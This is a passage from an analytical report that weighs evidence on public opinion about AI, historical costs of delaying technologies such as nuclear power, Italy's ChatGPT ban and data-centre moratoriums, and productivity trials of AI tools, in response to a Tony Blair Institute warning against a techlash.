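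Some of the gap is probably real, because it remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. But no statistical adjustment can recover the opinions of people who were not surveyed. TBI's explanation, that emerging economies have presented AI as a chance for growth, is plausible but untested by these data. The optimism also may not be stable. In Brazil, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from half in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 to 44 per cent.

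### Opinion before and after the September warnings

Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55 per cent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When Quinnipiac asked again after Coxon and Amodei had raised the alarm, the share was 53 per cent, with 34 per cent expecting more good than harm, according to its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Concern was about as high before the warnings as after them, so the techlash cannot be just a brief panic over a fortnight of bad news.

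The apparent size of the techlash depends a lot on which answers a survey offers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose it. Another 39 per cent said AI does more harm, up from 31 per cent in 2025, and 9 per cent said it does more good. The 39 per cent is almost the same as the 40 per cent Gallup recorded in 2023, before opinion improved for two years. Comparing only two or three points in time can easily give a false impression of a steady decline, and Our World in Data warns that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare.

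The biggest change is among the young. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. TBI had suggested that British opinion might warm as today's optimistic young people grow older, because only 16 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk. That assumes people keep their opinions as they age, but young Americans' opinions changed within two years, although young Britons' may not.

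British polls point the same way, though they are harder to compare over time. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the September warnings. In early October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five respondents were not fans of the AI giants. Britain's official statistics agency, the ONS, found in June that 41 per cent of adults did not think AI could have any positive effect on their lives.

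Many people may be hostile to AI without feeling strongly about it. When the ONS asked about important issues facing the country, people most often mentioned the cost of living (88 per cent), the NHS (78 per cent) and the economy (70 per cent). Americans also rank AI below inflation and the economy, although more of them now want Congress and the president to prioritise it, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister who resisted the techlash might lose fewer votes than the figures on worry about AI suggest, at least until AI affects people's wages or bills.

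### What people are worried about

Jobs come up in almost every survey. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created, and half expected something worse than a normal recession.

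People worry much less about their own jobs in the near future. In TBI's 2025 poll, fewer than 2 per cent of workers thought AI would take their job within a year. The fear is far more common without that time limit. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that one in three British adults, and nearly half of those under 50, think AI could put their job at risk. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, was worried about what would happen when self-driving trucks ran day and night on the interstate.

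Energy bills matter most when a data centre is planned nearby. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Of those opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use.

People's worries about AI and children are partly about the children's future work. King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, based on interviews in April 2026, found that parents were much more likely to be worried than excited. TBI found that fewer British adults were comfortable with AI tutors in primary schools (30 per cent) than in secondary schools (37 per cent).

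Many people fear that humans will lose control of AI, and this fear predates September 2026. In December 2025, 75 per cent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that it might threaten human survival. But 52 per cent told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

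The harms that Britons named most often to the ONS were more ordinary, and included difficulty telling whether news is fake (81 per cent), the use of personal data without consent (77 per cent) and cybercrime (63 per cent). Slower adoption in British offices would do little to reduce fake news or fraud from abroad. It would do slightly more to protect personal data, because fewer organisations would feed it into AI systems.

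### Trust and use

The Tony Blair Institute's press release *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) called a lack of trust in AI's output "the main barrier to adoption", because 38 per cent of respondents cited it. Privacy and data security came next at 32 per cent, then ethical concerns at 28 per cent. Cost was a barrier for 15 per cent.

This shows that distrust was the most common complaint, but not that it keeps the most people away from AI. Younger people are keener on AI than older people, yet they cited distrust more often. It was also a significant concern among people who used AI every week, and it had not stopped them. Among people over 55, the most common barrier was a lack of interest, which having auditors certify chatbots would not change.

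"Trust" also has a narrow meaning here, because people were complaining that AI produces unreliable content. That is often a sensible reason not to use it. Better models could remove that barrier without changing what people think of AI companies or the government.

TBI found a strong link between use and opinion. Among British workers who had not used generative AI in the past year, 56 per cent saw it as a risk to society, against 26 per cent of those who used it at work every week. After TBI adjusted for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, weekly users were still 20 per cent more likely to see AI as an opportunity.

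The adjustment cannot show whether using AI makes people like it or liking AI makes people use it. Some jobs may also suit AI so well that people in them are more likely to do both. TBI's summary calls the relationship "a self-reinforcing spiral", while the body of the same paper calls it "potentially circular". The appendix rightly warns against reading cause into the correlations. TBI's proposal for public open days and demonstrations still depends partly on the hope that experience creates trust.

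Trust in AI fell as its use spread, which suggests that using AI does not strongly increase trust in it. In 17 countries surveyed by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, employees' use of AI at work grew from 54 to 67 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while people's willingness to rely on AI declined in most of the countries. Gallup found that people in the United States felt more knowledgeable about AI in 2026 than in 2024, but liked it less. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that Britons saw about as much benefit in most uses of AI as two years earlier, but had become more concerned. Concern about software that assesses who is eligible for welfare rose from 44 to 59 per cent.

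Each of these surveys had different respondents, so using AI could still make an individual somewhat more trusting of it while bad news lowers everyone's opinion of it by more. To test this, a researcher could survey a group of non-users, give a random half of them free access and training, and survey the whole group again six months later.

The same figures are evidence against the idea that people need to trust AI before they will use it. In the March edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and the share who had never used it fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Over the same year, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use almost doubled in a year across the countries it covered, from 18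 to 34 per cent. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons used AI every week. TBI's poll found that about a quarter used generative AI weekly in 2025, though the two questions may not be strictly comparable.

AI use might have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) found that 42 per cent of people in Britain deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. So distrust may affect how much people use AI, and what they use it for, more than whether they try it.

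Trust probably matters most when people have no choice about AI, such as when software assesses their benefit claims, and less when they can ignore the output, such as a chatbot's recipe. Attitudes to particular uses fit this. TBI quotes earlier Ipsos research in which 66 per cent of people were comfortable with AI analysing traffic to cut journey times and 10 per cent with AI targeting political messages. In TBI's own poll, 40 per cent were comfortable with AI tailoring staff training, but only 17 per cent with AI monitoring workers. This gives TBI a better argument than the claim about barriers, because distrust could well make people resist AI in welfare or policing, where governments would impose it on them, even though it has not kept them away from chatbots.

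Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards would help. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, confidence in regulation and institutions had the strongest statistical link with trust, and four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards such as human oversight or independent assurance. Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, who contributed to TBI's paper, also connected enthusiasm for AI with trust in public institutions to regulate it (Margetts and Mökander, 2025, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*). People's predictions about their own behaviour are not very reliable, but these findings favour TBI's plans for assurance over a publicity campaign.

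### Stopped, slowed or regulated

Pollsters have asked Americans in several ways what should happen to AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a charity that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about a pause and about slow, regulated development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that asked about caution versus speed. A few days after Blair's warning, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

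| Poll | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until safety is proven; nearly three-quarters support slow, heavily regulated development |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025 | 8 in 10 favour careful development; 2 in 10 favour speed to stay ahead of countries like China |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
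| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% would slow down |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | 66% want more regulation, 12% less |

Fewer people support a halt when they can choose something milder. About two-thirds backed a pause when the Future of Life Institute asked about it separately, but only 30 per cent chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. A campaign group and an AI company could therefore each cite a poll truthfully, one to show that most Americans support a pause and the other that most do not choose one. Quinnipiac's question is the better guide to policy, because a government also has to choose between the options. In that poll, 77 per cent chose either to stop or to slow down.

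Regulation is more popular than either. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Navigator Research found majorities for more regulation among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and even among AI's heaviest users. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards, but its result is consistent with the others.

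British pollsters have less often asked people to choose between a halt, a slowdown and regulation. The King's College study found strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*). Elena Simperl, who directs the college's AI institute, concluded that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (quoted in Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, an advocacy project that used a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, similarly concluded that the public was not asking anyone to stop. Both conclusions may be right, but people can want both more regulation and a slower pace, as most Americans do.

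Blair's warning fits some of these opinions better than others. He was talking about using AI, but most of the Americans who want a halt or a slowdown were asked about developing it. People who want independent safety standards want something close to TBI's assurance, but compulsory.

The warning fits better where the public supports measures that would make AI scarcer or more expensive to use. Examples are opposition to local data centres and support for a tax on AI. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* found that 47 per cent of Britons supported such a tax and 20 per cent opposed it, after an entrepreneur had proposed taxing work done by AI instead of people. The tax would discourage firms from adopting AI even if it had no effect on the laboratories in California.

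Blair's appeal to national rivalry may also persuade fewer Americans than he hopes. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. About as many said this about protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China.

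## Countries that held a technology back

Economists' records of how technologies spread over two centuries, from the steamship to the internet, partly support Blair's warning of "profound and compounding disadvantage". Late adopters tended to be poorer, and the income gap between rich and poor countries widened for most of that time. But some countries that started very late caught up completely, and hardly any of the late adopters had chosen to wait. The best-documented cases of deliberate restraint are nuclear power, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and limits on data centres.

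### Late starts

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. It estimates that countries first used a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Nobody recorded when most countries got their first telephone or lorry, so the two economists had to infer the dates, using a method explained in an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008). Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so if a country's usage curve is still steep after allowing for its income, the technology probably arrived recently. The method dates the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to about 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It gave plausible and reasonably precise dates for about two-thirds of the cases with enough data, but failed in some African countries where decolonisation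 or civil war had disrupted the curve.

Comin and Hobijn estimated how much poorer than the United States each country would be if the two differed only in how late they adopted technologies. In their model, each extra year of average lag lowers income per head by about 2 per cent. The predicted income gaps were about a quarter of the real ones, which is a large share for one factor but leaves most of the difference to other causes. Comin and Hobijn treat a quarter as a minimum, because missing data on older technologies probably makes the poorest countries' lags look shorter than they were.

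In this model, a country that always runs ten years behind the leader is always about 18 per cent poorer, so the 2 per cent does not compound over time. If the country shortens its lag, it grows faster than the leader until it has caught up.

Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries before the 1850s, so the country fits Blair's warning better than countries that were simply poor. In 1870 its income per head was 42 per cent of the average for the countries now in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Japan then shortened its delay in adopting new technologies to match theirs, and by 1980 its income per head was 26 per cent above the average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan closed the gap in adoption in less time. They had often taken up technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones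 about as fast as rich countries.

Japan's history supports both sides of the argument. Isolation left the country with less than half the income of its peers, and it took most of a century to catch up. But it did catch up, so disadvantage does not always compound.

Latin America's early start in adopting new technologies evidently didn't keep it ahead, which is a problem for the compounding claim. Its countries adopted technologies invented before 1950 faster than average, and Argentina and Chile were among the world's richest countries in the late nineteenth century. Since the Second World War, Latin American countries have adopted new technologies more slowly than average, and several Asian economies have overtaken them.

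### Arriving on time and using it little

New technologies now reach countries much sooner after their invention. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), mechanical cotton spindles took 130 years on average to reach a country, and the internet took six. Yet average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. If late arrival were the main cause of that gap, it should have narrowed in the twentieth century.

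Comin and Mestieri attribute most of this to differences in how intensively countries used a technology. On a graph of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, getting the telephone late shifts a country's curve to the right, while installing few lines lowers it. The economists could therefore estimate the two effects separately, which they did for 25 technologies and 139 countries. Non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and the shortfall was larger for newer technologies. It was just under a fifth for spindles and more than half for the internet.

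They then put both trends into a model of economic growth, which reproduced about 75 per cent of the widening in the income gap between 1820 and 2000. Switching off one trend at a time shows which mattered more:

| Simulation | Growth in the West's income lead, 1820–2000 |
| --- | --- |
| Lags shrink and intensity diverges, as in the data | 2.95-fold |
| Lags shrink, but the intensity gap stays at its pre-industrial level | Almost none |
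| Intensity diverges, but lags stay at their pre-industrial length | 3.5-fold |

This is the best historical support I know of for Blair's argument. In the main simulation, incomes grew 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly outside the West for 180 years, so the gap compounded. It kept widening because poorer countries fell further short of Western use with each new generation of technology. But that pattern doesn't describe a country that is slow with one technology and later uses it and its successors as fully as anyone.

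Suppose Belgium kept AI out of its public offices for five years and then used it as much as Denmark. It would lose any benefits AI would have brought in those years, and probably a bit more while its staff learned to use it. It might well do worse if it allowed AI from the start but its officials only ever used it to edit emails. So TBI is right to care about how widely a country uses AI, but this is a stronger argument against rules that discourage use for decades than against a short pause.

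Delay would do the most harm if AI permanently raised the growth rate, as the industrial revolution did. Comin and Mestieri simulated that speed-up with adoption lags and intensity of use held at their early levels. In the simulation, the rest of the world began to benefit about 80 years after the West, and the West's lead had roughly doubled by 2000. Whether AI will have such an effect is a question for economic models, but even if it does, 80 years is much longer than any AI moratorium seriously proposed.

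Some newer technologies look more encouraging. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and mobile networks. It puts the intensity of 4G in developing economies at 135 per cent of that in advanced ones, but the 4G figures count people who live within reach of a network, including those who have no phone. For personal computers and the internet, it puts developing economies at about half the advanced level or less.

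### Cause and effect

Poverty can itself delay adoption. To estimate the lags, Comin and Hobijn have to assume that a country's economy drives its use of any one technology, and not the reverse. They then use a model to calculate what the lags would do to income. Their figure of a quarter comes from that calculation, not from observing countries that became poorer because they waited.

Comin and Mestieri also use a model, because an ordinary statistical comparison would mix up cause and effect. Their result therefore depends on how good the model is, though it changes fairly little when they vary the model. If they assume that demand for technology rises faster than income, for example, the share of the widening gap that they can explain falls from 75 to 67 per cent.

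The paper leaves open why the intensity of use diverged, which is the most important question for policy. It mentions several possible causes, including interest groups that block a technology, scarce credit, and missing complements such as roads for lorries. History would be strong evidence against giving way to a techlash if interest groups were the main cause. But if the main cause was bad roads, farmers would have been poor with or without an anti-lorry movement, and a minister speaking in favour of lorries would have changed little.

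The grouping of countries also slightly exaggerates the divergence. The "Western" group includes Japan, the most successful of the nineteenth century's latecomers, and counting it among the leaders makes falling behind look more permanent than it was.

### Nuclear power

The Tony Blair Institute traces the stagnation of nuclear power partly to the reaction to the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). It believes this denied many countries "cheap, clean and plentiful energy".

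Reactor construction had begun to slow before the first accident. Construction starts around the world peaked in 1976, three years before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and both borrowing and reactors had become expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compiled construction costs for reactors in seven countries. They found that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt nearly tripled among American reactors begun between about 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

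Costs then rose further for the roughly fifty reactors that American builders finished after 1979, as regulators ordered changes to half-built plants. The accident worsened a decline that was already well under way. TBI could reply that public pressure had also helped tighten safety rules before 1979, and that is probably part of the explanation. But those rules built up gradually over more than a decade, which is quite unlike a panicked ban after a disaster.

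The later accidents are better examples for TBI. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. France kept its reactors after the accident, and they still produce about two-thirds of its electricity. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in April 2023.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's reactor closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used hourly data from power plants to work out how the grid would have run with the reactors open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns led people to heat their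 homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident itself.

Both studies support TBI's view that fear of a technology can lead a country to do itself real harm. The estimated cost is between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of Germany's output, which was around €3 trillion a year in that period. The policy was bad and the deaths are serious, but the harm is far smaller than that suffered by a country that missed industrialisation.

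The harm from holding a technology back also depended on what replaced it. Germany burned more coal, which kills people every year even when the plants run normally. A council that declines to use AI for benefit claims goes back to clerks, who are slower and make mistakes too, but this doesn't cause deaths the way coal pollution does. In medicine the alternative might be worse. If an AI system catches cancers that radiologists miss, patients die while a hospital waits for approval, and their deaths are as easy to overlook as those from coal smoke.

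Reactors do show one way the harm from a pause can grow over time. They take many years to build, and when orders stop, engineers retire and suppliers close. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first started and finished in the United States in decades, came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original budget. China stopped approving reactors for only about a year and a half after Fukushima, and it now has more under construction than any other country. The length of the halt seems to matter a lot. A halt puts the skills of reactor builders at risk, so the closest parallel is a country that builds AI models or chips. An office that stops using a chatbot can start again quickly, though it will have lost some practice.

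### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy provides the only sizeable natural experiment with AI itself. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a fault let some users see other people's chat history. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day and let them back on 28 April.

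The ban is useful to researchers because the authority imposed it over privacy and without warning. The Italian economy had not suddenly worsened, and firms had no time to prepare. Any change in Italy that did not occur in similar countries is therefore probably an effect of the ban, unless something else happened in Italy at the same time.

Two papers study programmers through GitHub, where they store and share code. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers the first few days, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers four months. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines the share prices of listed firms. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), by the same team, examines financial analysts.

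| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Change during the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain; four working days before and four after | Whether a user produced any output that day | No significant change overall; less experienced users about 10% more likely to be active for two working days |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal; eight weeks before, four during, four after | Code contributions, proposed changes and new projects | Down 6.4% |
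| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italian firms and European firms of similar size, profitability and industry | Share prices of firms more exposed to generative AI | Down about 9%, with no clear recovery two months later |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Analysts in Italy and abroad who covered the same firm | Earnings forecasts | Fewer and less accurate |

An early version of the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much larger effect, with Italian developers' output falling by around 50 per cent in the first two business days. The fall was only in releases (finished versions of software that others can download) and only among users who had listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell from about 2.4 to 1.2 per cent, and the effect had gone by the third business day.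 Broader measures of activity showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer suitable to cite.

The two GitHub studies reached opposite results for beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they briefly did more without it, and that project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Beginners in early 2023 may have wasted time on faulty answers because they couldn't spot the faults. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's result covers only four working days just before Easter, and the effect faded within that time.

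The longer study is more informative about total output, although it counts contributions and provides little evidence of their quality. It also found an 8.4 per cent fall in developers' use of programming languages new to them. Such learning could compound if a ban lasted long enough. The 6.4 per cent is small enough for ordinary events to matter. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, and one day is about 5 per cent of the working time in a four-week ban. A comparison with France has to allow for the holiday.

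The ban also left people ways to use AI tools. Italians searched Google far more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, with the biggest jump on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed legal and available. The measured effects are therefore probably smaller than those of a ban on all such tools. The ban still had some effect, however. Many companies forbid VPNs on work machines, and analysts in Italy used AI less while the ban lasted, according to software that detects AI-written text.

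The 9 per cent fall in share prices is too large to be the value of four weeks of ChatGPT. If a firm's shares cost 15 times its annual profit, a month's profit is worth only about half a per cent of the price. Investors must have feared a longer disruption or been reacting to other news about these firms. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors less confident in the prospects of AI-exposed firms in Italy, perhaps because of uncertainty about future privacy rules. They found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole. Smaller and newer firms suffered more, which fits the idea that ChatGPT had been helping them to compete with established ones.

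If that explanation is right, much of the harm came from surprise, and a rule with a published timetable and a clear way to comply might have cost investors much less. This supports TBI's criticism of knee-jerk measures more than its general case against restriction.

The ban, though blunt, also won specific concessions from OpenAI within a month. OpenAI came back with an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and it also gave European users outside Italy more rights. These concessions count against TBI's claim that blunt restrictions do little about the problems behind them. None of these studies measured whether Italians worried less about AI afterwards.

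People use AI for far more of their work now than they did in April 2023, so the same ban would do more harm today. Researchers would still learn little from it about whether a country falls behind permanently, because they would need to study a restriction that lasted for years.

### Data-centre moratoriums

Limits on data centres last for years. Data centres used 14 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021, and the grid around Dublin was running out of capacity. In November that year, the Irish energy regulator told grid operators to judge data-centre applications partly by whether the site was in a congested area and whether the data centre could generate its own power or cut its demand when supplies ran short. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then signalled that Dublin would get no new data-centre connections until about 2028.

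The near-freeze mainly stopped newcomers. Companies that already had contracts kept expanding, and data centres' share of Irish electricity use reached 22 per cent in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and must eventually cover most of their annual use with new renewable power in Ireland. The near-freeze was a response to a physical shortage, so TBI is wrong to present it mainly as an example of politicians reacting to public misgivings.

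American restrictions are more local and usually shorter. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, halted new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply their drinking water. A year gives a city time to write zoning rules, and developers can look for sites elsewhere in the meantime. A national moratorium would remove that option within the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, arguing that democratic institutions needed time to catch up with AI. He also cited jobs and the power of a few very rich men, which a city council can do little about by refusing a planning permit.

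The investment lost to such rules is hard to count, because a project that goes elsewhere leaves little evidence. A local halt mostly moves construction to another town, which gets the investment instead. The first town can lose a lot of property tax, though data centres employ few people once they are running.

A moratorium on data centres could lower or raise household bills. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American electricity market, calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power capacity for 2025–26, which customers in Ohio, Virginia and other states pay. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. A moratorium should therefore help with bills where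 power is scarce, but may do nothing or even raise them where the grid has spare capacity. It would also do little for a town's bills if a neighbour on the same grid approved the data centre instead.

None of this has to slow adoption in the place that imposes the halt, because firms there can use AI that runs elsewhere. A solicitor in Dublin will not notice the delay if her chatbot runs in Sweden, and EU data protection law lets personal data move freely between member states.

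Singapore and Ireland have restricted data centres and are still among the heaviest users of AI. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the building moved to nearby Johor in Malaysia. Yet Microsoft estimated that 61 per cent of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the second-highest share in the world. Ireland came fourth with 45 per cent. The United States, which has far more data centres than any other country, was at 28 per cent. Singapore and Ireland are also rich, well educated and full of technology firms, so these figures can't show that a moratorium does no harm.

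Some users are exceptions because they need data centres under the jurisdiction of their own country's courts. A defence ministry may refuse to send its data abroad, and contracts or national rules require some hospitals to keep patient records in the country.

The argument also weakens as more places adopt moratoriums. If Dublin blocks data centres, companies can build them in Sweden. If most places with a decent grid blocked them, computing would become scarce everywhere, prices would rise, and the solicitor's firm might drop its subscription. A halt across the United States could have that effect by itself, so TBI's warning about moratoriums is much stronger for a national US halt than for one in Dublin or a city in Missouri.

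## Trials and workplace data: what adopters gain

The claim that slow adopters of AI fall behind assumes that fast adopters gain from it. They do on many individual tasks, but the gain is much harder to find in firms' sales or workers' pay, at least in data up to early 2026. British civil servants with an AI assistant report saving 19 to 26 minutes a day, while the Tony Blair Institute's estimates for the public sector imply a saving of about an hour and a half.

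### Programmers with and without AI

If people who use AI do better work than people who don't, the reason may be that keen and capable workers adopted it first. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to existing differences between workers, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains in a review of such trials.

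In an early trial, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, took 56 per cent less time than those without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that the task is unlike most programming, and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

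Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested AI on real work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks, about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting one change into several would not make AI seem more useful. Studies that count code contributions, including those of Italy's ChatGPT ban, can be distorted in this way.

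The researchers found that tasks took 19 per cent longer on average when the programmers were allowed to use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

The programmers knew their projects extremely well and worked to high standards, which left AI less to contribute, and fewer than half had used the main tool before. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows everyone down. For the argument about government, the programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time matters more than the slowdown, because most of the evidence from government is people's own estimates of time saved.

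By August 2025, many programmers had switched to agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a task largely by themselves. METR (2026) therefore ran a second trial, covering more than 800 tasks, with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Trial | Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 freelancers | −56% | −89% to −21% |
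| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a gain, though neither rules out zero. METR thinks they are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did withheld certain tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

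Withholding even a few tasks from a trial could hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take twenty hours each without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks, the trial shows no effect. But some of those long tasks might never have been worth doing by hand, in which case AI adds something useful but doesn't save 36 hours.

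METR believes AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, so the 19 per cent slowdown is out of date for current tools. Epoch AI, a research group, found further signs of a speedup in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, one engineer produced changes that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. But Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate those hours, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical users.

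Trials also tend to end too soon to show whether gains compound, the part of Blair's argument that most needs evidence. The Chinese company Alibaba ran two large trials in customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which some of 5,940 new staff received suggested replies from AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial with 647 workers, in which an AI agent handled suitable chats while staff supervised it. Both times, Alibaba gave the tool to everyone the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group. TBI's claim that practice makes early adopters steadily better would take years to test, and few companies will withhold a tool they like for that long.

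### Copilot in the civil service

From October to December 2024, the British government's biggest trial gave 20,000 employees in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and that 82 per cent would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

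The trial relied on users' estimates rather than timing their work. Near the end, users picked a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts averaged the answers, using the midpoint of each range and 60 minutes for the top one. The trial had no comparison group, and METR's study of programmers shows how wrong such estimates can be.

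Respondents were also keener on Copilot than licence holders in general. Only 2 per cent of the 7,115 respondents had never used it, while about 20 per cent of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If those inactive users saved no time, the average saving across all licences falls to about 21 minutes.
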